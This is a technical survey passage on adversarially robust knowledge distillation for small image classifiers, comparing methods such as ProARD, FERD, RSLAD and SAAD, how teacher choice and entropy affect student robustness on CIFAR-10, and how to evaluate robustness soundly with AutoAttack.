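A company that supports 50 kinds of device might need 50 students. Mousavi and colleagues' ProARD instead trains one large network from which users can cut out smaller ones. It first trains the full network with TRADES for 300 epochs. In three further stages of 120 epochs, it samples smaller versions and trains them with RSLAD, using the full network as the teacher and sharing its weights. The samples differ at first only in width, then also in depth, and finally in the size of the layers inside each block. Sampling all sizes from the start gave much worse students. To choose among more than $10^{19}$ possible networks, ProARD trains a small predictor on 2,000 measured students, then runs an evolutionary search that uses the predictor's estimates to find a good network within a compute limit.

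On CIFAR-10, the ResNet the search chose reached 87.0% clean accuracy and 54.2% under PGD-20, compared with 86.0% and 52.6% for a slightly smaller ResNet-50 trained with RSLAD. ProARD has no AutoAttack results. Mousavi and colleagues put the saving for 50 devices at 60-fold, which would mean the whole 660-epoch run takes less computation than training a single RSLAD student. Counting epochs alone, 50 runs of 300 epochs would take about 23 times as long as ProARD's 660, and this seems a safer figure for planning.

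*FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where the teacher is available without its training data. It trains a generator, with the teacher's help, to make substitute images. Because a student can resist attacks well on average and still fail badly on one class, FERD also tries to even out robustness across classes. It attacks the generated images, measures how close the teacher comes to misclassifying each class, and generates more images of the weak classes. It also spreads the attacks more evenly over the possible wrong classes.

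A ResNet-18 trained with FERD on CIFAR-10 scored 39.33% under AutoAttack and 19.60% on its worst class. The best earlier data-free method scored 36.37% and 18.50%. The gain for the worst class was larger with a MobileNetV2, from 13.70% to 20.10%. These students remain more than 10 points behind those trained on real images, though the difference is much smaller under PGD. The ResNet-18 scored 55.10% under PGD, nearly 16 points above its AutoAttack score, while CGARD's student scored 4 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. FERD's loss weights are also worth checking before reproducing it. As printed, they put 5/6 on the clean image and 1/6 on the attacked one, the reverse of RSLAD's best setting.

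### Requirements and uses

The AutoAttack figures below are for CIFAR-10 and come from different experiments, so they do not rank the methods.

| Addition | What it requires | AutoAttack result | When to try it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTARD | An ordinary teacher as well as a robust one | 46.18%, ResNet-18 | Only as a baseline, since B-MTARD improves on it at little extra cost |
| B-MTARD | The same, plus temperature updates | 47.44%, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy matters as much as robustness |
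| CIARD | Two teachers, with weight updates for the robust one | None | B-MTARD already works and there is compute to spare |
| PeerAiD | A second network trained with the student | 50.25%, ResNet-18 | The available teachers do badly on attacks against the student |
| KDIGA | Input gradients from both networks | None on CIFAR-10; 31.9% on ImageNet at a budget of 0.003 | Training attacks are too slow and the budget is very small |
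| MixACM | Access to the teacher's inner layers | 43.64%, WRN-16-10 | The student is at least a quarter of the teacher's size |
| DARWIN | A second, targeted attack | 52.24%, ResNet-18 | RSLAD works and training time can grow |
| CGARD | Teacher gradients at every attack step | 52.46%, ResNet-18 | Half a point of robustness justifies a cost like AdaAD's |
| ProARD | A weight-sharing network and a search | None | Many devices need different student sizes |
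| FERD | A generator trained with the teacher | 39.33%, ResNet-18 | The training data is unavailable |

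## Choosing the teacher

The most robust teacher available does not always produce the most robust student. In the first ARD experiments, Goldblum and colleagues found that a much more robust teacher hardly improved the student. Later experiments show that choosing the most robust teacher can lower a student's accuracy under AutoAttack by nearly 9 points, about twice the gap between the best and worst distillation methods.

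### Robust saturation

Zi and colleagues used RSLAD to distil six teachers into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. These are AutoAttack accuracies, with each student at its best checkpoint:

| Teacher | Origin of the teacher | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Own training, TRADES | 49.23% | 50.75% |
| ResNet-34 | Own training, TRADES | 50.46% | 50.64% |
| ResNet-50 | Own training, TRADES | 50.47% | 50.80% |
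| WRN-34-10 | Own training, TRADES | 53.08% | 51.49% |
| WRN-34-20 | Another group | 56.86% | 50.49% |
| WRN-70-16 | Another group | 57.20% | 50.27% |

The student does best with the WRN-34-10 teacher and slightly worse with the two larger, more robust teachers. Zi and colleagues call this robust saturation and attribute it to a capacity gap, in which the teacher becomes too complex for the student to imitate. They recommend a moderately large teacher.

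They also noticed that the three smallest teachers produced students more robust than themselves. The ResNet-18 gained 1.5 points from a teacher with its own architecture. They call this robust underfitting, meaning that one round of adversarial training leaves a small network less robust than it could be.

The evidence for saturation is weak. The six students' scores span only 1.2 points, without repeated seeds, and under PGD-20 the WRN-34-20's student scores only 0.1 points below the best. The decline also begins where the teachers start coming from a different group, so that group's training recipe could explain it as easily as the size of its networks.

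### Fifteen teachers and six methods

Lee and Chung ran a much larger comparison in December 2025. They took 15 teachers from RobustBench, which publishes the weights of robust models, and distilled each into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with six methods. They applied IGDM on top of AdaAD. The model names below give the first author and year of the work behind each teacher, and all figures are AutoAttack accuracies in per cent.

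| Teacher | Network | Teacher | ARD | IAD | RSLAD | AKD | AdaAD | IGDM | Student average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson2024 | WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 41.94 | 41.83 | 44.07 | 41.73 | 44.68 | 44.75 | 43.17 |
| Bartoldson2024 | WRN-82-8 | 71.59 | 44.93 | 45.07 | 47.59 | 44.02 | 48.63 | 48.80 | 46.51 |
| Wang2023 | WRN-70-16 | 70.69 | 44.59 | 44.75 | 47.38 | 44.53 | 48.47 | 48.66 | 46.40 |
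| Cui2023 | WRN-28-10 | 67.73 | 46.16 | 46.20 | 49.07 | 45.87 | 50.50 | 50.79 | 48.10 |
| Gowal2020 | WRN-70-16 | 65.87 | 45.88 | 46.84 | 48.89 | 45.82 | 50.82 | 50.82 | 48.18 |
| Rebuffi2021 | WRN-70-16 | 64.20 | 47.75 | 47.95 | 50.94 | 48.11 | 52.14 | 52.28 | 49.86 |
| Gowal2021 | WRN-28-10 | 63.38 | 40.94 | 40.85 | 41.08 | 41.13 | 43.01 | 44.26 | 41.88 |
| Huang2021 | WRN-34-R | 62.54 | 46.00 | 45.81 | 49.09 | 45.26 | 49.20 | 49.26 | 47.44 |
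| Dai2021 | WRN-28-10 | 61.55 | 40.64 | 40.52 | 42.28 | 40.61 | 42.87 | 43.92 | 41.81 |
| Sridhar2021 | WRN-34-15 | 60.41 | 47.72 | 46.89 | 49.89 | 46.29 | 51.50 | 52.26 | 49.09 |
| Carmon2019 | WRN-28-10 | 59.53 | 46.16 | 45.94 | 49.56 | 46.56 | 51.26 | 51.53 | 48.50 |
| Gowal2021 | PreActResNet-18 | 58.50 | 44.12 | 43.62 | 46.61 | 44.41 | 49.51 | 50.46 | 46.46 |
| Chen2021 | WRN-34-20 | 57.71 | 48.78 | 48.67 | 50.58 | 49.03 | 52.43 | 52.55 | 50.34 |
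| Chen2021 | WRN-34-10 | 56.94 | 50.82 | 50.55 | 52.21 | 50.95 | 53.24 | 53.45 | 51.87 |
| Sehwag2021 | ResNet-18 | 55.54 | 42.30 | 42.28 | 45.33 | 43.65 | 48.95 | 49.69 | 45.37 |
| Average | | 63.33 | 45.25 | 45.18 | 47.64 | 45.20 | 49.15 | 49.57 | 47.00 |

(The paper's own averages for four teachers differ from the scores beside them by up to 0.3 points. The averages here come from the scores.)

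The most robust teacher, at 73.71%, produces students that average 43.17%, which is worse than the 46.46% a ResNet-18 reaches in the same setting when trained with TRADES and no teacher. The Chen2021 WRN-34-10 is the best teacher for all six methods, although it is the second least robust of the 15, at 56.94%. The correlation between a teacher's robustness and its students' average is −0.32, which is not distinguishable from zero with 15 teachers.

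Average scores span 10.1 points across the 15 teachers and 4.4 points across the six methods. Part of that difference arises because larger groups usually spread more widely, but the teacher also accounts for more of the variance in the 90 scores. About 68% of the variance is associated with the teacher, 29% with the method and 3% with particular pairings of the two. Because the pairings matter so little, a good teacher for one method is a good teacher for the others. ARD, the oldest method, scores 50.82% with the best teacher, which equals or beats IGDM's score with 10 of the other 14 teachers.

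Some differences between methods hold up whichever teacher is used:

- IGDM is never beaten, though it ties with AdaAD once. Its average lead over AdaAD is only 0.4 points.
- AdaAD beats RSLAD with every teacher, by between 0.1 and 3.6 points. Zi and colleagues found RSLAD better than a close variant of AdaAD, but the TRADES WideResNet they used as the teacher is not among the 15.
- ARD, IAD and AKD average within 0.1 points of each other, so the refinements in IAD and AKD bring nothing overall.

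Hongsin Lee is the first author of both IGDM and this study, so the result for IGDM is not independent. When Lee and Chung repeated the runs for two teachers with three seeds, the averages differed from this table by up to 0.5 points. Chance is still a smaller concern, because 14 wins and a tie are hard to get by luck.

The comparison with TRADES is less reliable. Nine teachers have student averages above 46.46%, but only three have averages above the 49.23% that Zi and colleagues got from a ResNet-18 with TRADES.

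The capacity gap between teacher and student explains little of this. The four WRN-28-10 teachers are the same size, but their students average 41.81%, 41.88%, 48.10% and 48.50%. The Rebuffi2021 WRN-70-16 is about as robust as the Gowal2021 WRN-28-10 and seven times larger, but its students do 8 points better. The Sehwag2021 teacher has the same architecture as the student, so there is no gap, yet its students average less than TRADES.

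### Overconfident teachers

Lee and Chung used RSLAD to look more closely at two good and two bad teachers. The drop is the decrease in the student's PGD-20 accuracy from its best epoch to its last.

| Teacher | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Drop, points | Adversarial variance | Transferable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen2021, WRN-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 | 0.0059 | 98.1% |
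| Rebuffi2021, WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 | 0.0267 | 67.7% |
| Bartoldson2024, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 | 0.0834 | 19.9% |
| Gowal2021, WRN-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 | 0.3058 | 14.9% |

The bad teachers' students suffer from robust overfitting, which hardly affects the good teachers' students. The student of Zi and colleagues' largest teacher did not overfit this way, losing only 0.2 points between its best and last checkpoints, according to their supplement. The small decline they called saturation may therefore have a different cause from the large failures here.

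The bad teachers are also far more confident. Lee and Chung measured the entropy of each teacher's output, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, on training images attacked against the student. Entropy is 0 when a teacher is certain and 2.30 when it spreads its probability evenly over 10 classes. The bad teachers' entropies were mostly near 0. A soft label with almost no entropy is nearly an ordinary label, so training the student on it is similar to plain adversarial training and leads to the same overfitting.

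They connect confidence with overfitting through adversarial variance, which measures how much a student's outputs under attack depend on which images it was trained on. To estimate it, they split CIFAR-10 into two halves, distilled a student on each, and attacked both students on the same test images. They then took the normalised geometric mean $\bar y$ of the two outputs and averaged the KL divergence from $\bar y$ to each output $\hat y$.

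Suppose the first student outputs (0.8, 0.2) on an attacked image with two possible classes, and the second outputs (0.3, 0.7). The geometric means are $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.3} = 0.490$ and $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.7} = 0.374$, which normalise to 0.567 and 0.433. The divergences between this normalised mean and the two students' outputs are 0.139 and 0.153, and their average, 0.146, is the variance on this image. If the two students' outputs were identical, the variance would be 0.

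The measure comes from splitting the expected loss under attack into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,\hat y)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-y\log y\big]}_{\text{noise in the labels}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[y\log (y/\bar y)\big]}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar y\,\|\,\hat y)\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

The estimates depend on the number of splits. With five splits instead of two, each student trains on fewer images and the variance roughly doubles or triples, but the ranking of the four teachers doesn't change.

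The evidence so far is correlational and comes from teachers that differ in architecture, data and training recipe. In one experiment, Lee and Chung varied only confidence, by mixing the correct label into the Rebuffi2021 teacher's outputs and using $(1-\alpha)\,T(x) + \alpha\,y$ as the target. Adversarial variance rose steadily with α, and runs with more variance tended to overfit more. This is good evidence that confident targets cause unstable students, even if the bad teachers also differ in other ways. It also fits the early ARD results, where even a small label weight did harm.

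### Attacks that also move the teacher

Lee and Chung trace the overconfidence to a mismatch between the two networks' weaknesses. An attack on the student may hardly affect the teacher, in which case the teacher's output on that image carries no information about where the danger lies. They call an image transferable if the attack on the student moves the teacher's output closer to where an attack on the teacher itself would take it than to where it started:

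$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\big) \ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

Here $\delta_S$ is the perturbation made against the student and $\delta_T$ the one made against the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 on the clean image, and 0.5 each under its own attack. If the student's perturbation shifts the teacher to 0.6 and 0.4, the left side is 0.311 and the right side is 0.020, so the image is transferable. If it shifts the teacher only to 0.85 and 0.15, the left side is 0.012 and the right side is 0.270, so the image is not transferable.

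The perturbation does not have to fool the teacher, and it almost never does. The two bad teachers classify about 99% of the student's attacked training images correctly, and their accuracy stays above 94% even on the images where they are least certain. High entropy in these teachers therefore doesn't mean that they misclassify the images.

The share of transferable images strongly predicts the students' robustness. Lee and Chung report the share for all 15 teachers under RSLAD, and its correlation with the student averages in the large table is 0.94. But the share depends on the student as well as the teacher, because it is measured using the student's attacks. For the Bartoldson2024 WRN-94-16, it was 9.7% at epoch 90 of one run, compared with 19.9% in the table. A student that is failing for some other reason might also produce attacks that transfer badly, so the correlation does not show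 whether a low share causes poor robustness or results from it.

They tried to settle this by training on the two groups separately. After 90 epochs on all 50,000 images with the Bartoldson2024 teacher, they fixed the split and continued on one part:

| Images used after epoch 90 | Number | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 84.28% | 44.42% |
| Non-transferable only | 45,161 | 83.93% | 43.05% |
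| Transferable only | 4,839 | 80.70% | 44.00% |

Further training on the 4,839 transferable images, about a tenth of the data, gives nearly the same robustness as using all of it, and more than using the other nine tenths. This experiment intervenes on the training data, but Lee and Chung did not include a control that used 4,839 images picked at random, so it only partly establishes that the transferable images have special value. The differences are also small compared with the 8-point gap between this teacher's student and the best one.

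In another experiment, they strengthened the training attack by using more steps or a larger budget. The transferable share and the student's AutoAttack accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.94. A stronger attack can by itself make a student more robust, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of transferability either.

### SAAD: weighting images by the teacher's entropy

Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD), the method Lee and Chung built on this account, gives each image a weight equal to the teacher's entropy on it:

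$$L_{\text{SAAD}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,L_{\text{AD}}(x_i,\delta_i), \qquad w_i = H\big(T(x_i+\delta_i)\big)$$

The inner loss $L_{\text{AD}}$ can come from any distillation method, and the experiments use AdaAD with IGDM. If a teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest evenly among the other classes, the entropy is 0.08. If it gives the correct class 0.60 and again divides the rest evenly, the entropy is 1.55, and the image counts 20 times as much.

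Entropy stands in for transferability because testing for transferability directly would mean attacking the large teacher on every batch. The proxy is fair but not close. Given one transferable and one non-transferable image, the transferable one has the higher entropy 77% of the time. Lee and Chung also offer a lower bound, where the score is the left side of the test for transferability minus the right side:

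$$\text{score}(x) \ \ge\ H\big(T(x+\delta_S)\big) + \log m$$

Here $m$ is the smallest class probability in the teacher's output under its own attack. They admit that $m$ can be so small for an overconfident teacher that the bound becomes vacuous, and they describe the weighting as a heuristic. The problem also affects teachers that are not overconfident. With $C$ classes, the entropy is at most $\log C$ and $m$ is at most $1/C$, so the right-hand side never exceeds zero. An image is transferable when its score is at least zero, so the bound can establish transferability only in the useless case where every probability is equal.

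The case for SAAD is therefore empirical. These are AutoAttack accuracies averaged over three seeds, except in the last row, for which Lee and Chung give no number of seeds:

| Dataset and student | Teacher | TRADES | IGDM | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Bartoldson2024, WRN-94-16 | 46.46% | 44.94% | 50.34% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Gowal2021, WRN-28-10 | 46.46% | 44.76% | 50.35% |
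| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | Bartoldson2024, WRN-94-16 | 46.50% | 43.57% | 49.88% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | Gowal2021, WRN-28-10 | 46.50% | 44.83% | 48.29% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Wang2023, WRN-70-16 | 22.32% | 24.81% | 27.58% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | Wang2023, WRN-28-10 | 13.33% | 22.52% | 23.42% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Chen2021, WRN-34-20 | 46.46% | 52.55% | 52.69% |

With bad teachers on CIFAR-10, distillation otherwise does worse than TRADES, but SAAD beats TRADES by 2 to 4 points. It also beats IGDM by 3.5 to 6.3 points. Part of that lead comes from averaging the student's weights late in training, which the other methods in the table do not do. With a good teacher, SAAD's lead over IGDM disappears. Lee and Chung class all the teachers in the first six rows as ineffective, but that is wrong for Tiny-ImageNet, where every distillation method they tried beats TRADES by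 at least 4 points.

Changing the teacher works better than changing the method. A ResNet-18 trained with plain ARD on the Chen2021 WRN-34-10 scores 50.82%, slightly more than SAAD gets from either bad teacher. SAAD is useful mainly when the teacher can't be changed.

Adding the entropy weighting to ARD with the Gowal2021 WRN-28-10 raised the student's accuracy under a C&W attack from 42.22% to 50.39%, though Lee and Chung do not say whether weight averaging was on in that run. When they computed the entropy on clean images instead of attacked ones, AutoAttack accuracy with the same teacher fell from 50.35% to 47.85%. This drop suggests that the weighting does not help merely by shrinking the loss. The weights as printed do not average to 1, so a confident teacher shrinks the whole loss, and a smaller loss with the same weight decay might reduce overfitting by itself. If that explained the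 gain, clean images should have worked better than attacked ones, because their entropy should shrink the loss even more.

SAAD-C, a variant, adds clean-image distillation, weighted by β, on the images that SAAD neglects. At β = 0.2, it raises clean accuracy from 83.69% to 86.39% and lowers AutoAttack accuracy by 0.6 points. At β = 0.3, however, AutoAttack accuracy falls sharply to 42.65%.

The entropy weights add almost no computation, but the attack adds a significant amount. Lee and Chung avoid most of AdaAD's extra computation by replacing the teacher with a linear approximation during the attack, which requires one backward pass through the teacher instead of one per step. On an A6000 graphics card, SAAD ran 4.83 epochs per hour, AdaAD 1.23 and ARD 17.76. A 200-epoch run therefore takes about 41 hours with SAAD, 163 with AdaAD and 11 with ARD. SAAD also needs 26 GB of memory, compared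 with less than 5 GB for ARD.

### Images that small students cannot learn robustly

The 2025 paper does not explain why a confident teacher would make a student overfit. In May 2026 Lee and Chung proposed an explanation that again involves the student's capacity, but in a different role. They argue that some training images are too hard for a small network to classify robustly, and that the overfitting comes from the teacher's confidence on those images.

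To find robustly unlearnable images, they trained 60 models of each architecture: 10 seeds each of adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with four different teachers. They then attacked the training images with 10 PGD steps, using each model at its most robust epoch. An image counts as robustly unlearnable if all 60 models misclassify it under this attack.

| Network | Unlearnable images, CIFAR-10 | Share of training set |
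|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 18.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1% |

Whether an image is "unlearnable" depends on the network, the perturbation budget and how long training runs. A WideResNet can learn most of the images that a ResNet-18 cannot, and at a budget of 2/255 only 38 images are unlearnable for all the ResNet-18s. If adversarial training continues past the best epoch, the ResNet-18 eventually fits the images it had failed to learn, and Lee and Chung argue that it does so by memorising noise.

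They tested this by shuffling the labels of the unlearnable images and running ordinary adversarial training. The student still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on these images with the shuffled labels, and its test accuracy followed almost the same curve as before. Shuffling the labels of equally many learnable images seriously harmed test accuracy. This controlled experiment shows that the correct labels of the unlearnable images contribute almost nothing to robustness on new images.

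In a second controlled experiment, Lee and Chung varied the share of hard images the student saw by replacing up to 20% of the learnable CIFAR-10 images in its training sets with unlearnable ones. Overfitting got worse as the share of unlearnable images grew, both under adversarial training and under ARD with the Gowal2021 WRN-28-10. It did not get worse under ARD with the Chen2021 WRN-34-10, where the student left some of its training images unlearned. The experiment controls the share of hard images, but the teachers still differ in many ways besides confidence.

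### The two-layer model and its theorem

The theory reproduces this in a network simple enough to analyse. Each input consists of several patches, one carrying the signal and the rest random noise. The signal lies along a direction $u$ in learnable images and along a different direction $v$ in unlearnable ones. The student is a two-layer network whose weights can never have a component along $v$, so it cannot detect the signal in an unlearnable image. Both teachers give the correct class a high probability on learnable images. On unlearnable ones, the "good" teacher gives each of the two classes a probability of 0.5, while the "bad" teacher, which can detect $v$, gives the correct class a high probability.

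One line of calculus shows why this matters. Let $z$ be the student's output on the attacked image, with the sign chosen so that a positive value is correct, and let $s$ be the teacher's probability for the correct class. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to $z$ is

$$\sigma(z) - s$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the student's own probability for the correct class. On an unlearnable image $z$ starts near 0, so $\sigma(z)$ is about 0.5. The good teacher has $s = 0.5$, which gives a gradient of about 0, and the student leaves the image alone. The bad teacher has $s \approx 1$, which gives −0.5, so training keeps pushing $z$ up. The student cannot use the signal, and the only other thing in the image is the noise in the remaining patches.

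By the theorem, with high probability, the student learns $u$ from either teacher. With the good teacher, the student's response to the noise stays as small as it was at the start of training, and its robust test error tends to zero. A student of the bad teacher also memorises the noise of at least one unlearnable image, which gives an attacker a direction along which a small perturbation outweighs the signal. Its robust test error is therefore at least about one half, no better than guessing. Plain adversarial training fails in the same way if there are unlearnable images and succeeds if there are none.

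Real networks show a similar pattern. Between the best and last epochs of adversarial training, a ResNet-18 lost its robustness on 10.2% of test images. It still classified more than 95% of those images correctly without an attack, so it had kept the signal but no longer had enough margin to withstand one.

The theorem rests on strong idealisations:

- The student is blind to $v$ by construction, whereas a real student finds some images harder than others.
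- The number of unlearnable images is at most of the order of $\log d$, where $d$ is the dimension of a patch. That is a handful, compared with 5,217 on CIFAR-10.
- The dimension must be at least of the order of the number of images squared. For 50,000 images that is 2.5 billion, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values.
- The bad teacher is so confident that its outputs are practically ordinary labels.
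- The attack during training may change only the signal patch, but the attack at test time may change everything.

The last restriction arguably weakens the result, although Lee and Chung think it makes the result stronger because distillation fails even in a simplified setting. A training attack that never touches the noise patches leaves the student undefended in exactly the directions that the test attack exploits. Their simulation, with 200 training images and a dimension of 100, shows the same split between the two teachers well outside the conditions of the theorem, but its training attack still leaves the noise patches untouched. The theorem is best read as proof that the mechanism is possible, and the experiments on CIFAR-10 as the reason to think it operates in practice.

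### Choosing by entropy on hard images

If the mechanism is right, a good teacher should be uncertain on the images its student cannot learn. Lee and Chung compared two public teachers that differ greatly in this respect. One is a Gowal2021 WRN-70-16, with 66.10% AutoAttack accuracy and an average entropy of 0.059 on the hard images. The other is the Chen2021 WRN-34-20, with 57.71% and 1.882. The figures below are for ResNet-18 students at the end of training:

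| Method | Low-entropy teacher, AutoAttack | High-entropy teacher, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% |
| Average | 40.68% | 50.59% |

Students of the less robust teacher score 10 points higher on average, and at least 8 points higher with every method. Robust overfitting accounts for about half of this gap. At the end of training, students average 54.97% under PGD-20 with the less robust teacher and 42.46% with the more robust one, a gap of 12.5 points. These averages are 0.53 and 7.23 points below those at the students' best epochs, where the gap is about 5.8 points. Stopping early can therefore recover much of the accuracy lost with a confident teacher, but not all of it.

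The two teachers differ in size, data and training method, so comparing them cannot by itself show that entropy is responsible. The wider evidence is also correlational. Across 19 public teachers, entropy on the hard images correlates with the student's final robust accuracy at more than 0.9, while the teacher's own clean and robust accuracies predict it poorly. Self-distillation comes closest to a controlled test with real teachers, because the good and bad teachers were two checkpoints from one training run.

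Finding the hard images with 60 models would be absurdly expensive, but one model is enough in practice:

1. Train one network with the student's architecture by plain adversarial training, and keep its most robust checkpoint.
2. Attack every training image with 10 PGD steps against this checkpoint, and keep the attacked images it gets wrong.
3. Run each candidate teacher on those attacked images and average the entropy of its outputs.
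4. Choose the candidate with the highest average.

The whole procedure takes one adversarial training run plus a forward pass per teacher over part of the training set. A reference model trained with TRADES works about as well.

The ranking makes sense only among teachers that are already robust, because an untrained network has nearly the highest possible entropy on every image and teaches the student nothing. All 19 candidates scored at least 55.54% under AutoAttack, and Lee and Chung admitted only teachers more robust than the student could become alone. When they compared four teachers at several budgets, the choice of teacher mattered less at a small budget. The best and worst students were 13.6 points apart at 8/255. At 2/255, where hardly any images are unlearnable, they were 2 points apart and the highest-entropy teacher was only second best.

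Neither paper tries the simplest intervention, raising a confident teacher's temperature until its entropy on the hard images matches a good teacher's. If the student then recovered, the choice of teacher would matter much less. Otherwise, high entropy would be a marker of good teachers rather than what makes them good. The Chen2021 teachers were trained with low-temperature distillation, so they learned from soft labels themselves, which may have given them advantages besides high entropy.

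The procedure is unnecessary for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because the large table already compares teachers for that setting. The default teacher to compare others against is the Chen2021 WRN-34-10, listed on RobustBench as Chen2021LTD_WRN34_10. No comparable table exists for a MobileNetV2 student, another dataset or a privately trained teacher, so the entropy test is the best available guide in those cases.

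## Measuring the student's robustness

A student's robust accuracy depends on how it is measured, and an early mistake in the measurement spoils every later step. A sound evaluation goes in this order:

1. Fix the perturbation budget, in original pixel values.
2. Choose the checkpoint using images held out from the training set.
3. Run AutoAttack on the full test set.
4. Check that the student's gradients are not misleading the attacks.
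5. Repeat the training with other seeds.

Croce and colleagues fix the perturbation budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet. These budgets are for pixel values between 0 and 1, but many training scripts then subtract each colour channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which is about 0.25 on CIFAR-10. An attack that applies 8/255 after this rescaling changes the original pixels by only about 2/255, so the student looks far more robust than it is.

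### The best checkpoint and the last

Students of overconfident teachers lose much of their robustness late in training. Lee and Chung report each student's PGD-20 accuracy at the end of training and its drop since the peak. Adding the two gives the best score. These are ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Gowal2021 WRN-70-16 teacher, best | Last | Chen2021 WRN-34-20 teacher, best | Last |
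|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 49.55% | 41.51% | 54.54% | 54.14% |
| IAD | 49.63% | 42.01% | 53.61% | 52.90% |
| RSLAD | 47.68% | 40.26% | 54.61% | 54.30% |
| AdaAD | 50.23% | 42.20% | 56.91% | 56.41% |
| IGDM | 51.39% | 46.33% | 57.80% | 57.09% |

The choice of checkpoint hardly matters with the Chen2021 teacher, but with the Gowal2021 teacher it changes the student's measured robustness by 5 to 8 points. That is more than the gap between the best and worst methods when each is measured at its best checkpoint. IGDM leads ARD by 4.8 points at the last checkpoint but by only 1.8 at the best, so most of its final lead comes from overfitting less. Comparing ARD's best checkpoint with IGDM's last would put ARD 3 points ahead.

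The scores of the last and best checkpoints are both worth reporting. The last shows what the recipe produces without early stopping, and the best shows what early stopping can recover, provided that the selection doesn't use the test set. Choosing the epoch with the highest test accuracy inflates the score, because the checkpoint is selected partly for happening to suit the test images.

To estimate this effect roughly, suppose ten checkpoints are equally robust and any two of them disagree on 10% of 10,000 test images. Their scores would then vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.22 percentage points. The highest of the ten would be on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so reporting it would inflate the result by about a third of a point. Choosing the checkpoint with PGD-20 and then reporting its AutoAttack accuracy doesn't remove this inflation, because the two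 attacks succeed on many of the same images.

Holding out 1,000 training images avoids choosing a checkpoint on the test set. With that many images, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is about 1 point, which is too large to separate neighbouring epochs but small enough to easily detect a fall of 5 to 8 points. In Lee and Chung's 200-epoch schedule, the peak usually came around epochs 100 to 110, just after the first cut in the learning rate, so checkpoints should be saved most often during that period.

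Averaging the weights from late in training has as large an effect as choosing the checkpoint. With a Gowal2021 WRN-28-10 as teacher, Lee and Chung found that averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of six existing methods by between 2.9 and 6.0 points. The gap between the highest and lowest scores among ARD, IAD, RSLAD, AKD and AdaAD shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6. SAAD, which uses averaging by default, led IGDM by 5.6 points when IGDM did not use it and by 2.2 when both did.

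### How much AutoAttack changes the score

PGD-20 is good enough for choosing a checkpoint, but not for reporting the final result. Lee and Chung tested their CIFAR-100 students, all ResNet-18s, with PGD-20, a C&W attack and AutoAttack. The distilled students had a Wang2023 WRN-70-16 as their teacher.

| Training | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack | Drop from PGD-20 to AutoAttack, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
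| Adversarial training | 19.65% | 19.79% | 18.66% | 0.99 |
| TRADES | 25.12% | 23.11% | 22.32% | 2.80 |
| AKD | 24.35% | 21.80% | 20.61% | 3.74 |
| ARD | 24.97% | 22.22% | 20.84% | 4.13 |
| IAD | 25.21% | 22.41% | 21.00% | 4.21 |
| RSLAD | 27.27% | 23.91% | 22.66% | 4.61 |
| AdaAD | 28.00% | 24.40% | 23.15% | 4.85 |
| IGDM | 29.68% | 25.91% | 24.81% | 4.87 |
| SAAD | 32.71% | 29.36% | 27.58% | 5.13 |

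Every distilled student loses more accuracy than either baseline when AutoAttack replaces PGD-20, so PGD-20 overstates the gain from distillation. RSLAD's lead over TRADES shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.3. IAD matches TRADES under PGD-20 but trails it by 1.3 points under AutoAttack. On Tiny-ImageNet, the drop is 0.8 points for adversarial training, 3.8 for TRADES and 5.9 to 6.9 for the distilled students. The pattern doesn't hold for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, where baselines and distilled students alike lose between 2.5 and 3.9 points.

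For TRADES and the distilled students on CIFAR-100, about two thirds or more of the drop already appears under C&W. This suggests that the drop comes mainly from the loss the attack uses rather than from AutoAttack's extra steps. The cross-entropy gradient pushes up each wrong class in proportion to its probability. If a student gives the correct class "cat" 0.5, "dog" 0.2 and eight other classes 0.3 between them, only 40% of that push goes to "dog", the class most likely to overtake "cat". An attack on the gap between the top two logits puts the whole push on "dog". Soft labels teach students to spread their probabilities in this way, so the weaker cross-entropy attack would overstate their robustness the most.

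Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the differences between teachers. For the ten students in Lee and Chung's checkpoint comparison, accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20 by an average of 1.8 points with the overconfident Gowal2021 WRN-70-16 as teacher and 4.4 points with the less confident Chen2021 WRN-34-20.

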